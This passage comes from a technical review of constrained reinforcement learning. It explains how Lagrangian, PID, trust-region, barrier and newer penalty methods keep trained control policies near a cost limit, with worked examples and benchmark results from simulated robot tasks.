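| Subtract 0.05 × excess² | 25.5 |
| Add 0.1 × ln(slack) | 23 |

The squared penalty leaves the policy slightly over the limit because a small excess adds almost no penalty. The logarithm keeps it inside because the term falls without bound as the slack approaches zero. Both approach 25 only as the penalty becomes infinitely steep. The plain excess penalty reaches 25 at any κ above the multiplier, here 0.05, but nobody knows the multiplier in advance. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that choosing a very large κ to be safe can amplify errors in the estimated gradients.

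### How the multiplier update works

Instead of guessing the penalty, the designer can let training adjust it. The usual method starts from the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

For a given multiplier λ, training changes the policy to make L as large as possible. The right λ is the one that makes this maximum as small as possible. Raising λ by one unit changes L by −(C(π) − d), so a downhill step of size K gives the update:

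λ ← max(0, λ + K( C(π) − d ))

The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while the policy is under it. It can't go below zero, since a negative value would reward the policy for exceeding the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline in safety benchmarks, combines this update with PPO.

Suppose that K = 0.002, that λ starts at 0.045, and that the car learns the best policy for the current multiplier before each update. The fast policy is best at first, and its cost of 40 raises λ by 0.03 to 0.075. The brisk policy is then best. Its cost of 20 lowers λ by 0.01 a round, to 0.065, 0.055 and 0.045, at which point the fast policy is best again. Over each cycle of four rounds, the average cost is 25 and the average reward is 9.25, the same as in the best mixture. But no single round produces a policy with a cost of 25, and a designer who keeps the fast policy gets one whose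 cost is 15 over the limit.

Real training changes the policy only a little between updates, which delays its response to the multiplier. Suppose the car's expected cost changes by 200 × (0.05 − λ) per round. It then rises by 10 when the multiplier λ is zero and holds steady when λ = 0.05. The middle columns of the table show the basic update with K = 0.002, and the last two show the update with a correction, explained below.

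| Round | Cost, basic update | λ after update | Cost, with correction | λ after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35.0 | 0.020 | 35.0 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 0.052 | 35.0 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 0.083 | 31.0 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 0.101 | 27.0 | 0.062 |
| 7 | 23.7 | 0.099 | 24.6 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 14.0 | 0.077 | 23.8 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 0.044 | 24.0 | 0.048 |
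| 10 | 9.9 | 0.014 | 24.4 | 0.048 |
| 11 | 17.1 | 0 | 24.9 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 27.1 | 0.004 | 25.1 | 0.050 |

In the first round the car has slack, but λ is already zero and can't fall further, so nothing slows the rise in cost. By round 4, λ is roughly right, but the cost is still 16 over the limit, so λ keeps climbing to twice the right value. This drives the cost far below the limit, and λ needs several rounds of slack to come down. In round 11 it reaches zero and the cycle restarts. The cost averages about 25 over a cycle, but a policy saved in round 4 would be aggressive and one saved in round 9 would be very conservative.

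### Why the cost oscillates

As long as λ stays above zero, the update adds up all past errors:

λ = λ₀ + K × (sum of C − d over all rounds so far)

Control engineers call this integral control. λ can settle above zero only when the cost equals the limit, so a run that settles there has no slack and no lasting violation. The drawback is that λ responds late. It keeps rising until the cost has dropped back to the limit, so when the cost oscillates, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this shift in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

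Treating the rounds as continuous time makes the cause visible. Write e for C − d, and b for the effect of the multiplier on the cost, which is 200 for the car. Then e changes at the rate b(0.05 − λ) and λ at the rate Ke. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives:

e″ = −bK e

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The period is 2π/√(bK), or about 10 rounds for the car. If the car reaches the limit with λ = 0, the overshoot is 0.05 × √(b/K), or about 16. Quadrupling K would halve both the period and the overshoot.

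In general, the oscillation is damped to some degree. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the damping comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost as functions of the policy's parameters. With enough curvature of the right sign, the oscillation dies out. The car example has no damping because its cost responds linearly to the multiplier.

### The PID update

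Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the update, which turned it into the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) familiar from heating systems and cruise controls:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev))

Here I is the running sum of e, which also stops at zero, and C_prev is the cost in the previous round.

The proportional term K_P e responds to the current violation and vanishes as soon as the violation ends. In the spring equation it adds the missing friction:

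e″ + bK_P e′ + bK_I e = 0

With the correction in the table (K_P = 0.003, K_I = 0.002), the cost peaks at 35 instead of 41 and settles near 25.

The integral term is still necessary because, once the cost is at the limit, the other two terms are zero and only the accumulated sum can hold λ at 0.05. With the proportional term alone, the car's cost would settle about 17 above the limit, because only a permanent violation would keep λ up.

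The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the policy breaks the limit. In round 2, the cost has just risen from 15 to 25, so K_D = 0.003 would immediately raise λ to 0.03, and the next cost would be 29 instead of 35. The term ignores decreases in cost, so it never slows them.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves towards goals or buttons on a floor with hazards. Runs last 1,000 steps, and touching a hazard incurs a cost. The main comparison used four tasks, from a simple point-shaped robot to a four-legged one with 12 joints. To measure violations, they added up the excess over the limit across all rounds of training:

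Σ max(0, C − d)

On the 12 rounds in the table, this measure gives about 53 for the basic update and 28 for the corrected one. It doesn't count rounds like 9 and 10, in which the car loses reward by being too cautious.

The basic update produced oscillations or slow overshoots in most of the tasks. In one task with the four-legged robot and a limit of 50, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, as the spring equation predicts, but it also lowered the return. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping the return high over a wide range of K_I.

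A second four-legged task, with a limit of 200, showed why a high integral gain reduces reward. With K_I = 0.1, noise in the measured cost made the multiplier swing between extremes, so the robot learned almost entirely from reward in some rounds and almost entirely from cost in others. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the robot could improve its reward in every round. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

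Later results are less favourable to PID. Belouadah and colleagues compared it with the basic update on nine *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks with a cost limit of 25. For a one-legged hopping robot, PID raised the return from 607 to 1,579 at about the same cost. But when a point-shaped robot had to reach goals, the return was only 6.4 with PID, against 21.8 with the basic update, even though PID's average cost was about at the limit (25.1) and the basic update's was below it (22.0).

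Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner among PID, the basic update and the best fixed weight. The ranking changed between tasks and between cost limits on the same task. They tried only one setting of the PID gains, without a derivative term, so their result reflects typical use more than what careful tuning could achieve. In the first version of their study, the basic update matched the best fixed weight on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others. A changing multiplier takes the policy through different stages of training, which can evidently produce a better policy than a fixed weight does.

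The starting value of λ also matters. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, a large starting value or gain can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

### What happens when the reward changes scale

If a designer measures distance in decimetres instead of metres, every reward becomes ten times larger. The best policy under the constraint stays the same, but the right multiplier for the car rises from 0.05 to 0.5. A fixed penalty of 0.1, which used to select the brisk policy, now selects the fast one.

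An adjustable multiplier eventually reaches 0.5, but it takes longer. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing all the gains by 10. Under the overshoot formula, dividing the gain by 10 roughly triples the overshoot.

Their remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖, the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. At λ = 1, the two gradients then have equal weight in the policy update, whatever the units of reward and cost. They tested this on a point-shaped robot with a cost limit of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The scaling made the three training curves, which otherwise differed greatly, almost coincide.

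This rescaling corrects for the units but doesn't make one multiplier right for every task. Spoor and colleagues used it in their experiments, and the best fixed weight still varied between tasks.

### Newer corrections

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, strengthens the penalty only while the policy is over the limit. In the notation used for the cost gradient g_c, its effective multiplier is:

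λ + α max(0, C − d) / ‖g_c‖²

The second part is a proportional term whose gain adapts to the task. The more a small change in the policy moves the cost, the larger ‖g_c‖ is and the weaker the correction, which prevents overshooting. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the violation that one step should remove.

On the task where PID had scored 6.4, CSPO earned a return of 23.8 with a cost of 23.7. On the hopping robot, it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit, with a cost of only 7.1. It outperformed several policies that used almost the whole limit while leaving 18 units of slack, so unfinished training probably lowered their returns more than caution did. CSPO depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when violations are rare.

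Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from control engineering. They make two changes. The first is a moving target. Early policies are often far over the limit, and an attempt to correct the whole excess at once makes the multiplier shoot up. Their controller instead follows a target r that starts at the current cost C₀ and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is:

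r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct) e^(−ct)

With a starting cost of 65, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is 54 at time 10 and 27 at time 50. The method therefore allows violations early in training, as long as they shrink on schedule.

The other change is an observer, a small calculation that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than the multiplier, such as noise or reward learning. The controller then compensates for that part. The result is close to a PID update with r instead of d as its target, and its gains depend on how quickly the observer adapts. The method uses the observed cost curve to set a minimum for that speed, so the designer has less to tune.

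The table shows the share of training during which the policy exceeded the limit on a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals.

| Training algorithm | Basic update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The gain was large for PPO and TRPO, which learn only from fresh data, and small for TD3 and DDPG, which reuse old data. Results for PPO varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. On a task where the car pushes an object, TD3 also improved, dropping from 81% under the basic update to 41%.

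Much of the improvement seems to come from the moving target. In a separate test with PPO on the racing car, the full method was over the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving target and 79% with PID. Approaching the limit faster generally made results worse. With c = 0.25 instead of 0.1, violations rose to 63%.

Some policies trained with ADRC also had a lower final cost. For a simulated swimming robot trained with PPO, the average cost was 16.8 with ADRC and 22.4 with PID. ADRC also reduced the share of violations from 28% to 14%, while the reward was about 2% lower. Some of that improvement may reflect a more conservative policy. All of these tests were simulations.

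### Why a limit of zero breaks the update

With d = 0, the update becomes λ ← λ + KC. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier λ can't fall.

A multiplier that never falls does no harm if the machine has no disturbances. λ would rise past the threshold of Massiani and colleagues, the policy would stop failing, and λ would stop rising. But a policy in training still makes occasional mistakes, and each one raises λ permanently. If the car speeds for half a step per drive on average, λ grows by 0.001 per round. After 1,000 rounds it has gained 1, which is 20 times the correct value for a limit of 25.

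As λ grows, it eventually stops the policy from learning its task. To keep the training steps stable, Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, the reward has only 1% of the weight. The policy may then avoid speeding by hardly driving, and because λ can't decrease, the reward can't regain the weight it would need for the policy to try again.

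In their review *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that with a limit close to zero, a policy often either fails to improve or still incurs some cost. They add that the right multiplier may be infinite in critically dangerous states. This fits the theory, which gives no upper bound on the multiplier at d = 0.

Small limits cause problems even when they are above zero. In one round, the multiplier λ can fall by at most Kd, the step size times the limit, because the cost can't be negative, but its rise has no such cap. After one round with a cost of 100, λ needs three zero-cost rounds to return to its earlier value if the limit is 25, but 99 if the limit is 1. A tight limit therefore tends to make policies overly cautious for long stretches after a mistake.

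When d = 0, the integral term of a PID update can't fall, although the proportional and derivative terms can. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that the integral grows rapidly when the constraint is very tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the integral with a weighted average that gives old errors less and less weight. This lets the multiplier come down again, but it loses the main advantage of integral control. Once the old errors have faded, only a continuing violation can keep the multiplier above zero, so a policy that still needs a penalty settles slightly over the limit.

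Another remedy is to cap the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues capped it at 100 in their PID runs. When the limit is zero, a multiplier that reaches its cap acts as a fixed penalty. The policy's safety then depends on whether the cap is above the threshold for that task, which the designer usually doesn't know.

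## How do methods that restrict each policy update behave near the limit?

A Lagrange multiplier reacts to a violation after it occurs and can take several rounds to reach the right value. Other methods build the cost limit into every policy update. Before changing the policy, the training program predicts how the change will affect the expected cost and adjusts the change to meet the limit.

### Constrained policy optimisation

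Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed the best-known of these methods, CPO. One round of training has five steps.

1. The program runs the current policy πₖ and estimates its expected cost C(πₖ).
2. It limits how far the new policy may move. The average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities change, must be at most δ. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region. If a car draws its braking force from a bell curve of fixed width, δ = 0.01 lets the centre of the curve shift by about 14% of a standard deviation.
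3. It predicts the new policy's cost from the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a once in state s and then returning to the current policy. The prediction must meet the limit:

   C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

   The average covers the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there.
4. It replaces the reward and the predicted cost with straight-line approximations and looks for the best change Δ in the parameters:

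   maximise ⟨g_r, Δ⟩  subject to  C(πₖ) − d + ⟨g_c, Δ⟩ ≤ 0  and  ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The matrix H describes how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In step 5, the method shortens the update if the prediction from step 3 still breaks the limit.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

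Δ = −√( 2δ / (g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c) ) H⁻¹g_c

The two-parameter policy with g_r = (0.3, 0.1) and g_c = (0, 2) illustrates each case. Suppose the trust region allows steps of length up to 3.

| Cost before the step | CPO's step | Change in reward | Cost after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 under the limit | (2.85, 0.95) | +0.95 | 3.1 under |
| 1 under | (2.96, 0.50) | +0.94 | At the limit |
| At the limit | (3, 0) | +0.90 | At the limit |
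| 4 over | (2.24, −2) | +0.47 | At the limit |
| 10 over | (0, −3) | −0.30 | 4 over |

When the policy is well inside the limit, each update follows the reward gradient. At the limit, the policy keeps improving through changes to the first parameter, which has no effect on cost. Nothing in the update favours staying below the limit, so a policy that can still gain reward by increasing cost ends up at the limit.

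The last row shows the weakness of the recovery step. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that CPO's problem has a solution only if some policy in the trust region meets the limit. They let the update miss the limit and penalize the amount by which it misses. With a penalty weight of 1, the step in the last row becomes (0.47, −2.96), which removes 5.9 units of cost instead of 6 and loses about half as much reward.

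Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area, or earned reward for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. With a simple point-shaped robot, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. When they trained a four-legged robot with an ordinary multiplier instead, it met the limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In the tasks with the point-shaped robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

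### The worst-case bound

CPO's prediction uses the states that the old policy visits, but the new policy may visit others. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

To find ε, take the new policy's average cost advantage in each state, ignore its sign, and pick the largest value. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is:

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

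If the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Even at d = 0, the bound is below this maximum only if ε is below about 0.07. A single state in which the new policy's action adds 0.1 speeding steps on average is therefore enough to make the bound useless. Reducing the factor multiplying ε to 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths, and each update would then barely change the policy.

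*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for an extension of CPO and notes that this bound also loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. Neither bound accounts for errors in the estimated advantages and costs.

In practice, CPO does violate the limit, but by far less than the bound allows. In the nine-task comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, where the limit was 25, CPO's final cost was 18.3 for a humanoid robot and 33.3 for a car that had to press buttons.

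Achiam and colleagues recommend a deliberate margin for this reason. They increase each step's cost by a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. A policy that keeps this inflated total at the limit therefore has a true cost below the limit. In their tests, the addition compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation error. In most of the tasks, CPO kept the inflated cost close to the limit, so the true cost was further below it.

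### Switching between reward and cost

CPO has to solve a small optimisation problem in every round. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, replace it with a simple rule:

- If the estimated cost is at most d + η, take a step that raises the reward.
- Otherwise, take a step that lowers the cost.

Here η is a small tolerance. Any standard training algorithm can supply the steps, and the first policy doesn't have to meet the limit. Xu and colleagues argue that the immediate switch is the main advantage over multipliers, which can stay high for many rounds after the cost has come down.

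CRPO has proven upper bounds of order 1/√T on both the lost reward and the constraint violation after T updates. For policies too large to store as a table, the best earlier bound on the violation of a multiplier method shrank as 1/T^(1/4). Halving the violation bound therefore takes four times as many updates with CRPO and sixteen times as many with the multiplier method.

Near the limit, CRPO switches between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. In the two-parameter example with steps of length 3 and no tolerance, each reward step adds 1.9 units of cost and each cost step removes 6. The policy's cost rises above the limit, falls well below it, and takes three or four reward steps to exceed it again. CRPO returns a randomly chosen policy from those that passed the check, and these have about 3 units of slack on average. Steps a tenth as long would reduce this to 0.3. The slack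 therefore depends on the step size, which the designer usually chooses for other reasons.

### Log barriers

A log barrier keeps the policy inside the limit by making the last units of slack very valuable. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add one to the objective of PPO. With a single limit, the policy maximises:

R(π) + ln( d − C(π) ) / t

The designer chooses t. The gradient of this objective is:

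g_r − g_c / (t × slack)

The barrier thus acts as a multiplier of 1/(t × slack), which grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit. The policy therefore settles strictly inside, where this equals the price of cost, λ:

slack = 1 / (tλ)

For the car with a cost limit of 25, λ is 0.05, so the slack is 2 units at t = 10 and 0.4 at t = 50. If the limit is 15, λ rises to 0.25, and the slack at t = 10 falls to 0.4. A barrier leaves the least slack where allowing extra cost would raise the reward most, which may be where a designer would want more slack. Multiplying the reward by ten also divides the slack by ten.

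The lost reward is easier to predict, because Liu and colleagues show that it is at most m/t when there are m limits.

1. Let π_b be the policy where the barrier objective stops improving, and let λ_b = 1/(t × slack) be its multiplier. At π_b, the gradient of R(π) + λ_b(d − C(π)) is zero. Assume that π_b therefore maximises this sum.
2. The maximum equals R(π_b) + λ_b × slack, which is R(π_b) + 1/t.
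3. The best policy within the limit has reward R* and non-negative slack, so its sum is at least R*. It follows that R* ≤ R(π_b) + 1/t.

Each of the m limits adds 1/t to the bound on the loss. For the car at t = 10, the true loss is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which equals the bound.

The proof requires at least one policy that stays strictly below every limit. The assumption in step 1 holds if the designer can choose among all policies, because reward and cost are then linear in the occupancy measure. For a neural network, a point with zero gradient may be only a local optimum, so the bound can fail. The result concerns the approximate objective that PPO maximises in each round, and it does not account for errors in the measured cost.

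Liu and colleagues found that raising the barrier parameter t increased both reward and constraint cost but slowed training. In their tests, the barrier method achieved higher reward than CPO at a lower constraint cost, and CPO stopped improving once it met the limit.

Later comparisons give different results. Belouadah and colleagues measured a final cost above 25 for IPO in eight of nine tasks, with a maximum of 34.7. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* found that IPO exceeded three of four limits, by 3% to 9%. A barrier can confine a policy only if the steps are small and the cost is accurately known. One long step or one underestimate of the cost can take the policy past the limit, where the logarithm isn't defined.

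### Pushing back before the limit

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 give opposite answers to one question: what should the update do to a policy that still has slack?

The preemptive-penalty method keeps the log barrier and repairs it near the limit. It subtracts a penalty φ, which depends on the excess g = C(π) − d:

- φ = −ln(−g)/τ  if the slack is at least 1/τ²
- φ = τg − ln(1/τ²)/τ + 1/τ  otherwise

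The two pieces of the penalty meet with the same slope, τ. From there to the limit and beyond it, the penalty is a straight line, so the policy always has a gradient leading back. To guide exploration near the limit, the method also adds a bonus, active only there, for actions whose effect on cost is large compared with the remaining slack. The proven gap is m/τ plus a term for the largest possible bonus.

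If we ignore the bonus, the policy settles at a slack of 1/(τλ), as it would with an ordinary barrier, provided that λ is below τ. If an extra unit of cost raises reward by more than τ, the slope of the barrier's linear part is too small to offset the gain, and the policy can cross the limit.

In tests on four running robots, the preemptive penalty's final cost was always 3% to 6% below the limit. Its return was higher than IPO's on two of the robots and slightly lower on the other two, where IPO exceeded the limit. On the four-legged robot, for example, where the limit was 465, the preemptive penalty reached a return of 3,752 at a cost of 449, and IPO reached 3,966 at a cost of 505. As with the barrier, a larger τ raised both return and cost.

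Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worry that a penalty which starts only at the limit changes the gradient too abruptly. Their method, IP3O, subtracts η times the following function of the excess g:

- g  if g ≥ 0
- α( e^(g/α) − 1 )  if g < 0

Inside the limit the function is negative, so slack earns a small bonus. The bonus levels off at ηα, which keeps the policy from retreating ever further for its sake. The corresponding multiplier is η beyond the limit and ηe^(−slack/α) inside it. Setting this equal to λ gives the resting slack:

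slack = α ln(η/λ)

For the car with η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this is 0.35.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever η is at least λ. The car is a counterexample. Its objective is 9.25 at the limit. With 0.35 units of slack, it loses 0.017 in reward but gains 0.025 in bonus, which raises the objective to 9.258. Their proof fails for policies just inside the limit, where the bonus outweighs the lost reward.

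The IP3O experiments also show that α affects the policy. On two running robots with a limit of 25, α = 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations, and α = 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward. Larger values improved safety little. Across two benchmark suites, with α set to 0.5 or 1, IP3O had the lowest violations overall. In a third suite, with α = 0.1, it was slightly worse than the best method.

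### Correcting by steepness

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, leaves a policy with slack to its ordinary multiplier and concentrates on the way back after a violation. The shortest step that returns to the limit, to a first approximation, is:

Δ = −( C − d ) g_c / ‖g_c‖²

With g_c = (0, 2) and an excess of 4, the second parameter must fall by 2 to remove the excess. If the cost were ten times as steep, with g_c = (0, 20), it would have to fall by only 0.2. A fixed penalty takes a larger step when the gradient is steeper, even though a smaller one would be enough. CSPO is designed to remove the same fraction α of the excess in both cases. Its correction is zero within the limit, so it does not change which policy is best under the constraint.

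The proof that a violation shrinks applies only to violations above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward gradient can outweigh the correction, and the multiplier has to remove the remaining violation.

CSPO's average cost was under the limit of 25 in all nine tasks. In the four navigation tasks it was between 23.4 and 24.4, and CSPO had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. Its cost varied more for the running and swimming robots, from 4.8 to 24.5. A two-legged running robot had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5 with CSPO, and 2,798 at a cost of 24.2 with the PID update. Recovery also took longer where the cost was steep, at 6.2 rounds against 2.3 for the humanoid.

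### Pulling the policy outward

The boundary-seeking policy gradient of Fan and colleagues treats slack as an error to correct. It starts from the theorem that the best policy uses up the whole cost limit whenever the limit binds. Its update has two parts:

Δ ∝ [ g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c ] − η( C − d ) g_c / ‖g_c‖

The part in square brackets is the reward gradient without its component along the cost gradient, so to a first approximation it raises reward without changing the cost. The other part lowers the cost of a policy that is over the limit and raises the cost of one that is under it. For the two-parameter policy with η = 0.1, the update is proportional to (0.3, 0.5) when the cost is 5 units under the limit, (0.3, 0) when it is at the limit, and (0.3, −0.4) when it is 4 units over.

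Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side. If the policy also converges, it ends at a point where, to first order, no small change that keeps the cost at the limit improves the reward. The theory assumes exact gradients, an exactly known cost and a cost gradient that never vanishes. It doesn't cover the PPO version they run, which estimates the excess with a formula they call a heuristic.

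The experiment compares the boundary-seeking method with two gradient methods, CRPO and ESPO, on one task in which a point-shaped robot drives to goals. The boundary-seeking method earned the most reward and stayed close to the cost limit, while both baselines settled well below the limit. Fan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a general ranking. They also left out the multiplier methods, although the basic update and CSPO both ended within about 3 units of the limit on a similar task.

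The boundary-seeking update can make a policy less safe without increasing its reward. Suppose the car's cost limit is 50 but its best policy has a cost of 40. The update would still push the cost towards 50, making the car speed more. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero and stop affecting the policy.

The table shows the weight that each of the five designs gives to a unit of cost. The correct weight is 0.05, and the gradients come from the two-parameter policy. The settings are t = τ = 10 for the barriers, η = 0.1 and α = 0.5 for IP3O, α = 0.3 for CSPO with its multiplier at 0.05, and η = 0.1 for the boundary-seeking method.

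| Method | Price with 5 units of slack | Price with 1 unit of slack | Price when 5 over | Resting slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 0.02 | 0.10 | Undefined | 2 |
| Preemptive penalty | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 |
| IP3O | Almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| CSPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Boundary-seeking | −0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The negative entry means that the boundary-seeking method pays the policy to incur cost.

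### When the limit is zero

A hard constraint corresponds to d = 0, and none of these designs handles it well. No policy has slack, so the log barrier is undefined everywhere. The preemptive penalty and IP3O always operate on the linear part of their curves, so they become fixed penalties of τ and η.

When the cost limit is zero, CPO must bring the predicted cost to zero in every update or fall back on its recovery step. CRPO takes only cost-reducing steps until the estimated cost falls to its tolerance. Both methods may go for long periods without optimizing for reward, and Kanwar and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to address this problem. In CSPO, the multiplier can't decrease once it has risen.

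If the cost varies smoothly with the parameters, the gradient g_c also shrinks to zero as the policy becomes safe, because zero is the lowest possible cost. This violates an assumption of the boundary-seeking theory. It would also make CSPO's division by ‖g_c‖² unstable if CSPO's program did not cap the result.

### Aiming at the limit with noisy cost estimates

Training programs estimate the cost from a limited number of drives. If the cost of single drives has a standard deviation of 20 and each round contains 100 drives, the average has a standard error of 2. Suppose the average costs of the trained policies also scatter around their target with a standard deviation of 2. If the target is set at the limit, about half of the policies will exceed the limit.

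The boundary-seeking correction is proportional to the measured excess, so noisy high and low readings cancel out and the cost stays centred on the limit. A barrier reacts more strongly to a low reading of the slack than to a high one, so moderate noise makes it more cautious. If the true slack is 2 and the readings alternate between 1 and 3, the average multiplier is 0.067 instead of 0.05, which pushes the car's resting slack up to about 2.4. But with a standard error of 2, about 16% of readings at a true slack of 2 would fall beyond the limit, where the barrier is undefined.

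Staying inside the limit is most justified when a violation is much worse than a small loss of reward. For the car, a slack of 3.3 would keep 95% of the policies within the limit and reduce reward by about 0.16, less than 2%. The same slack loses more reward on tasks where tightening the limit reduces reward more sharply.

A designer can use a method that tracks its target closely without accepting violations in half of the policies. Training it against a limit of 21.7 instead of 25 gives the same 3.3 units of slack. This is more transparent, because the designer sets the slack directly and can match it to the measured noise. The slack depends on the step size in CRPO, and in a barrier method it depends on t and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is unknown before training.

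Such a target protects only against errors that average out. If the cost estimate is always 5 too low, a method that keeps the estimate at exactly 21.7 produces a policy with a true cost of 26.7.

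## Where do trained policies end up in benchmark tests?

In simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, most constrained training methods produce policies whose costs are within a few units of the limit, above or below. In walking tasks, the costs are often far below the limit. When the limit is zero, some policies still violate it in most runs, and others rarely violate it because they hardly attempt the task.

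### What the scores measure

Many published comparisons use *Safety-Gymnasium*. Its robots include a simple point, a car, a racing car and two four-legged machines. In the navigation tasks, a robot reaches a series of goals, pushes a box to them, presses the right button or moves in a circle. It incurs a cost for touching pillars, fragile vases or moving objects called gremlins. It also incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or entering a hazard, a marked patch of floor that the robot can cross. The velocity tasks set speed limits for walking and swimming robots.

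A robot that passes 1 cm from a hazard incurs zero cost, the same as one that passes 1 m away. Average cost therefore measures slack but not safety margin, and most papers report only average cost and reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports profiles of violation depth on eight of the tasks. It checks whether each method meets the limit of 25 before comparing rewards, so that a method gets no credit for reward earned by breaking the limit.

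The same cost limit is stricter in some tasks than in others. Kanwar and colleagues estimate that a policy has to incur a cost of around 17 to make progress in learning the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 when a point robot pushes a box, and well below 1 in the velocity and circling tasks.

The original results from 2023 already showed that a low cost is hard to interpret. On the six velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than ordinary PPO, and it used about half of the cost limit on average. When a four-legged robot had to reach goals, PPO-Lagrangian had zero cost but earned only 5% of PPO's reward. The PID version also had zero cost, but it earned no reward. Those robots avoided the hazards because they had not learned to reach the goals.

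### Results with a limit of 25

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, a much faster set of tests that runs on graphics processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 settings in all. They trained each method for 500 million steps with each of ten random seeds, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. Several tasks are harder versions of older ones, so most scores are not comparable with those from *Safety-Gymnasium*.

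FOCOPS combines a trust region with an adjustable penalty on cost, and Sauté adds the unused part of the cost limit to the policy's observations. P3O penalises only the cost above the limit. The table shows reward as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's reward, followed by cost, for the easiest level of each of two tasks.

| Method | Settings with cost below 25 | Point robot driving to goals | Humanoid with a speed limit |
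|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 3 of 24 | 100%, cost 100 | 100%, cost 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 94%, cost 24.9 | 45%, cost 12.0 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 102%, cost 25.1 | 4%, cost 3.1 |
| PID | 19 | 93%, cost 24.9 | 45%, cost 14.3 |
| P3O | 17 | 92%, cost 25.2 | 30%, cost 19.3 |
| CRPO | 14 | 91%, cost 24.8 | 53%, cost 29.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 74%, cost 10.2 | 41%, cost 1.0 |
| Sauté | 6 | 93%, cost 94.0 | 53%, cost 480.5 |

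With the point robot, small detours were enough to avoid most of the cost. Five methods finished within 0.2 of the limit, with a quarter of PPO's cost and at least 91% of its reward. In one recorded run, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO drove around most of them and reached 31.

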